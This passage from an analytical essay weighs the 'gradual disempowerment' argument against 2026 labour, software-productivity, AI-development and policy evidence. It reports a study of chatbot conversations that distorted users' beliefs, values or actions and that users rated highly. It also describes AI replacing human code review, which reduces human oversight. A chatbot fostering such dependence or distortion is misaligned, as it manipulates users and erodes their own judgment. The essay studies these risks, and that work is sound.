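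Duvenaud also explained why AI advisers and elections might not save people. Everyone may see a bad outcome coming and still fail to cooperate, as happened before the First World War. Governments may give citizens only restricted AI that would not help them organise an effective protest. Voters may keep electing politicians who promise to protect human jobs but have no workable way to slow automation. The last claim is the weakest, because a government can slow automation by taxing companies and licensing products, though this may be expensive. Duvenaud needs competition between countries to explain why a government would not do so.

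### Could anything refute it?

A defender could make a simpler reply, which Kulveit and colleagues have not made to Jedlička. Their argument is conditional. If workers won a treaty that removed the advantage of replacing people, the argument's condition about rules would no longer hold, but that would not refute the argument. On this reply, Jedlička's examples of resistance are reasons to doubt that the conditions will hold, but they don't settle whether disempowerment would follow if the conditions did hold.

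The reply is logically sound, and it separates Kulveit and colleagues from people who think the future is fixed. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", argued in a post, "The future of AI is already written", that developers have little choice between automating whole jobs and building tools for workers. Drago rejected this in *Technocalvinism* and argued that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. He has a stake in this as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is trying to keep people's expertise under their own control. Kulveit and colleagues could agree with him, though they would doubt that such choices last under competition.

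Critics can also find determinism almost anywhere if they ignore the conditions attached to a claim. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds it in warnings that AI will destroy humanity without radical action, and in the investor Marc Andreessen's faith in markets and technology. It also finds it in the work of DAIR, a research institute that promotes community resistance to AI but thinks existing powers will shape the technology unless people dismantle them. The first and third positions are predictions about what will happen unless people act, so they are not fatalistic.

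But an argument that survives every objection in this way may have very little content. Suppose that in 2050 AI does most of the work in some country, but its citizens still control their government. A defender of the argument could reply that AI is not yet good enough at the remaining jobs, that the country has faced unusually weak rivals, that one country is too small a scale to judge by, or that disempowerment will take another thirty years. Any of these might be true, but if a defender can always choose one of them afterwards, no country could ever be evidence against the argument.

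Jedlička's alternative is no easier to refute. He expects AI's future to branch, reverse or change suddenly, which is compatible with nearly any history. He admits that he has no systematic procedure for building scenarios, and that events might follow the gradual story for a long time before an unexpected revolution. Zachary, in Technology and Society, repeats a complaint that the political theorist Langdon Winner made about 25 years earlier. Winner thought constructivist methods were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" on questions people face now.

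Zachary is himself uneasy about determinist talk. He worries that politicians such as Bernie Sanders describe AI as an outside force acting on society, though most scholars think society shapes it. But he notes that Sanders also proposes a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich, so the language doesn't stop Sanders from trying to change the outcome. Zachary wants scholars to use determinist analysis to look for the limits that technical systems impose. The gradual disempowerment argument would be more useful for that purpose if its defenders said in advance what would prove them wrong.

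Researchers could test the argument in countries where AI does most of the work and wages therefore supply less than a fifth of public revenue. They would count only countries whose firms still face foreign competition and that have signed no treaty against replacing people with AI. "Gradual Disempowerment" implies that within, say, twenty years, citizens in most of these countries would lose the power to remove a government or raise taxes on AI companies. If citizens in most of them kept that power, the argument would be wrong about what protects people.

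This test would come too late to help anyone if the losses were irreversible. An earlier test could compare industries instead of countries, recording how often strikes succeed as AI takes over more of each industry's tasks. If workers in the most automated industries kept winning strikes as often as before, and as often as workers in other industries, employers' need for labour would matter less than the argument requires. A defender could fairly reply that the state still needed everyone else's work and taxes, so the result would count against the economic part of the argument more than the political part.

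## Do the conditions hold for AI in 2026?

No country has automated enough of its work for tests like these, but researchers can use statistics and field studies from 2026 to check whether the argument's conditions are beginning to hold. They can look for signs that AI is replacing people, that competition puts firms and states that hold back at a disadvantage, and that public control is too weak to change the rules. The remaining condition is that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Researchers can't test this yet, since institutions still need people.

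### Workers' share of income

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues treat the share of American output that goes to workers as a sign of how far the economy depends on people, and say it has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Recent figures are lower. The labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The Bureau had reported 53.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported 53.7 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Commerce Department data show a still lower share of national income, 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, 2026).

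The three measures count different things, so the gap between them does not mean that workers lost ten points in a couple of years. Kulveit and colleagues took their 60 percent from an international database that treats part of what self-employed people earn as pay for labour. The Commerce Department's figure counts only employees. The bureau's measure includes the self-employed but leaves out farms and government. On that measure, workers lost one point in half a year, and they had lost considerably more in the 2000s, before firms had AI chatbots.

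The labour share also falls whenever prices rise faster than the labour cost of each unit of output. A bakery that sells a loaf for 1.00 and spends 0.53 of it on wages has a labour share of 53 percent. If it raises the price to 1.02 and changes nothing else, the share drops to 52 percent. Something similar seems to have happened in the second quarter of 2026. Hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent and consumer prices at about 6 percent, while total hours worked went up slightly. Fear of being replaced by AI might have held pay down, but pay often lags when prices jump, so these figures can be explained without AI.

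If AI were already doing much of the work that people used to do, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures are volatile. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 percent over the full year to that quarter, which is also the average since 1947.

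### The office jobs nobody advertised

Replacement may show up first in particular kinds of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had continued on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers stress that the shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

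The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in the main white-collar industries grew by 1.9 percent a year, and found a shortfall twice as large. Assuming an extra half a percentage point of growth a year for seven years adds about 3.5 percent to expected employment, which is more than a million jobs in a workforce of this size.

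The timing doesn't point clearly to AI either. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the employment peak in these industries to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots can hardly have started the decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree, which the Burning Glass researchers also mention, are more plausible causes. Since the peak, output has kept growing while employment has fallen by 1.9 percent. AI replacing workers would produce that combination, but so would firms gradually cutting staff after hiring too many people.

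The figures on junior jobs are stronger evidence, because they compare industries over the same months. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, it hardly changed. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that recent graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as tough as in a major recession. But technology companies are also sensitive to interest rates, so even a comparison between industries can't isolate AI's effect.

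If AI caused much of the gap by reducing hiring, that weakens Jedlička's case that people who lose work will resist. A graduate whom nobody hired has no colleagues to organise and cannot strike. She can vote and protest, but she may not know which companies would have hired her or whether AI was the reason they didn't. A firm that shrinks by not hiring therefore reduces its dependence on people without facing the kind of resistance that croppers and threshers put up.

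### What happened when a company doubled its output

Studies of programmers give a closer view, since AI has gone further in software than in most work and software leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before adding them to the product. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

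Other things changed at the company in those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use didn't change at the same time. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first used the tools and the rest with continued use. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median code change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

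If each developer produces 1.46 times as much, a company that wants the same output as before could cut a team of 100 developers to 68. This company instead increased its total pull requests to 3.1 times their earlier number while output per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. In such a firm, AI raises output per person without replacing anybody, as long as customers want enough extra software.

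It is uncertain whether the conditions hold. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers using the latest agents, which work on a task unattended, saved 180 percent more sets of changes than they would have without AI. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (installable versions). In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers were slow to find them. Their data also omit software that companies write for their own use.

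Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release, and AI's output piles up in front of them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage shows what that means. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and let finished output be

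(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If C doubles while H stays at 1, output rises by 21 percent. If C rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent.

People are indispensable where they are the bottleneck, which is some reassurance against gradual disempowerment, but the same formula gives a firm a strong reason to remove them from that stage. With C at 2.8, doubling what the human stage can handle would raise output from 1.24 to 2.27 times the original. The next improvement worth paying for is therefore an AI that reviews code, since writing still more code is worth almost nothing.

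The company in the study by He and colleagues did this. Each reviewer's load doubled, and within months of the announcement AI was checking more changes than people. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the company had no obvious reason to regret the switch, but reversals are a crude measure of quality and would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

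This is the best evidence so far for the replacement condition. The developers kept their jobs but had less say over what went into the product, so the evidence concerns authority more than employment. He and colleagues regard the company, which set no limits on AI use, as unusually favourable to AI, and its results as an upper bound for other firms.

### Asking a chatbot what to say

People can also hand decisions to AI without an employer asking them to. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic team and two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot. They used an automated tool to rate each conversation for its potential to lead a person to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions they might later disown. Some people asked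 for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and seem to have sent them almost word for word.

Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day might still have tens of thousands of them. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why, and the people who give ratings may have changed.

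Their more important finding for the argument is that users gave these conversations higher approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will tend to encourage such conversations, and a company that discourages them may lose customers. The market is therefore selecting for something that people may later regret, though nobody has forced them into it. However, the study measures influence over one's own life, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with influence over economies and states. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two may be connected, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams have stopped exercising their own judgment, valuable work will drift away from human values while humans are still nominally doing it. This is a hypothesis, and rates below one in a thousand give it little support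 yet.

### A promise that depended on rivals

Kulveit et al. expect firms to adopt AI because holdouts lose business. Employers have moved fast, sometimes ahead of the evidence. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Yet in an early-2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI than without it, while believing it had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since then. Managers who required them at the time were acting on a forecast or following a fashion, and Dafoe's vicarious selection predicts their behaviour in either case.

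Evidence is missing on whether the firms that refused to replace people survived as well as similar firms that did. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, gives a reason to doubt that firms that refuse would always lose. Firms that stop hiring juniors save money at once, but they also stop producing the experienced staff who know why a system works as it does and can repair it in a crisis. Rohde offers no new data, but if he is right, some of the firms that replaced people will be at a disadvantage in ten years, provided the rivals that kept hiring juniors survive that long.

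Competition among AI developers is easier to observe. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Suppose four developers have equal market shares and are equally likely to cause a disaster. If one pauses, the risk falls by a quarter at most, and by less if its customers move to the other three. That developer also bears all the losses from pausing. If all four pause, the risk from all of them falls and none loses customers to the others. Each might therefore sincerely want a general pause but refuse to pause alone.

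A company's account of its motives is limited evidence, like Stalin's speech about catching up with the West, because Anthropic also earns money from every new model. But the condition can hold even if we can't separate the profit motive from the stated one. Anthropic made a public promise that mattered to its reputation and was meant to hold under competition, and it didn't hold. This is one of the clearest cases of competitive pressure in the debate, but it is a single case, and it concerns how cautiously companies build AI more than whether other firms use it to replace people.

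The pressure would be stronger still if AI were speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the difference. If the estimate is right, a developer that pauses for six months now falls as far behind as one that paused for a year did then. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail because Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

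Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's part in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may differ, they may be measuring different things, or the effect may be recent. Any of these would leave rivals unsure how far ahead the leader is, and they would probably assume the lead is large and hurry.

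Governments add to the pressure to develop AI quickly. Rohde argues that once politicians treat AI as a matter of national advantage, restraint becomes politically difficult even where the technology has obvious limits. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which slows China but doesn't reduce either country's reason to compete. Dafoe thinks this kind of rivalry leaves people the least choice, although, as in the Cold War, only two leading parties would have to agree to restraint.

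### Votes, an order and a declaration

Heilbroner thought machines would drive history only while public control of technology was rudimentary. Public control of AI in 2026 is uneven, and different controls bind different parties.

On 3 November, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. By CNBC's count, they sided against the industry in nearly all of them, across ten states, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes are evidence against the idea that rich AI companies have already captured politics, at least at the town level.

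Local refusals do less to change the terms of competition. If 50 towns would suit a new data centre and 40 refuse it, the company builds in one of the other ten, perhaps paying more for land or power. The 40 towns protect their water, as they wanted, but AI development is hardly affected. If refusals became common enough to make computing scarcer throughout the country, every developer building there would face higher costs, and replacing a worker with AI would become more expensive. Even then, the effect would depend partly on other countries, because developers could build abroad.

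The federal government has stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. The government can therefore stop a leading developer within days, which is far from rudimentary control. But Anthropic's rivals kept selling their best models during the withdrawal, so customers could buy from them instead. OpenAI later limited the initial release of a model at the government's request, which suggests that officials may come to treat developers more alike. If they applied the same test to every developer before each release, no developer would gain by skipping it.

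Officials, rather than voters or legislators, made the June decision, so it is no more evidence of citizens' influence than China's control of its firms is. Officials who can switch off a model can also demand one that serves their own purposes.

France and five other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It is the only one of these measures meant to cover competitors in several countries at once, and an agreement of this kind could change the terms for all of them. But the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Keeping these promises puts a company at little disadvantage to competitors outside the Call, because the promises barely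 restrain it.

Less visible rules may matter more. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll tax when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages. A worker who earns $100 therefore costs her employer $107.65, and an AI system that does the same job for $104 is cheaper. Without the tax, the worker would be cheaper. A legislature could remove this advantage by taxing both alike. Because every firm in the country would face the same rule, domestic rivals could not undercut an employer who kept his staff, though foreign rivals still could.

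Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that people with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. That would restore some of workers' bargaining power against employers. It would do less for their power over the state, because the state would be paying them out of taxes on AI. In the earlier example of a government that gets 95% of its revenue from AI companies, a strike by publicly paid carers would not reduce that revenue. The carers would still have some leverage, because the government would have to answer to the families who depended on them.

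### Does slow adoption refute the argument?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the case for patience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. For instance, superintelligence might find new drugs rapidly, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

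Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will transform society on its own by overcoming such obstacles. They note that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold this belief, which the older debate calls hard determinism. They also reject the opposite view, which treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and requires technology to fit around them. They want to reform institutions so that AI's benefits arrive sooner and its harms do less damage.

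Much of the year's evidence supports them, including the ten months that the software company took to reach its target and the modest rise in releases on GitHub. Kapoor and colleagues add that when AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and those whose results are not. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but its estimate concerned well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true.

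But Kulveit and colleagues give no date, so their argument does not depend on AI spreading quickly. Obstacles might delay the outcome without changing it, as the weak tax in the earlier example moved the halfway point from year 25 to year 94. Slow adoption would refute the argument's premise about AI's abilities only if firms that replaced people gained no advantage. That could happen if some human contribution remained necessary and scarce, however good the models became.

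Delay still matters because it gives people more chances to change one of the conditions. Suppose that in any given year there is a 3 percent chance that the main competitors agree on common rules for replacing people with AI. The chance of agreement would be about 53 percent over 25 years and about 94 percent over 94 years. Slow adoption could therefore prevent the outcome without refuting the conditional. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is the point in dispute. If people lose influence along the way, the yearly chance will fall, and a change that takes a century may never alarm anyone enough to act.

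Slow adoption inside existing organisations doesn't guarantee slow adoption overall, either. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was only 12 percent and not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. But if old systems do hold AI back, a new company without them could overtake an established one that takes twenty years to reorganise. This could not easily happen to a court or a tax office, which has no competitor within its own country, and it would be harder in medicine, where a new hospital needs a licence like any other.

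Kapoor and colleagues also see the same people differently from Kulveit and colleagues. An official who must approve a clinical trial slows the arrival of a drug, but she also has a say over what companies may do to patients. Letting AI check the evidence would speed up her work and may save many lives, but it may also leave her with less influence. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to keep their purpose as they change, so they would presumably want to preserve her judgment on important decisions. Reformers would have to choose this deliberately, because a reform judged only by speed would remove her.

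How long such people stay in place depends on why they are there. The software company kept human reviewers until it had a cheaper alternative that worked, then began to do without them within months. Tokugawa lords kept their old guns for two centuries because the shogun's rules covered every lord in Japan. A hospital that needs a doctor's signature by law will keep employing the doctor, however good the machines are, as long as the same law binds competing hospitals.
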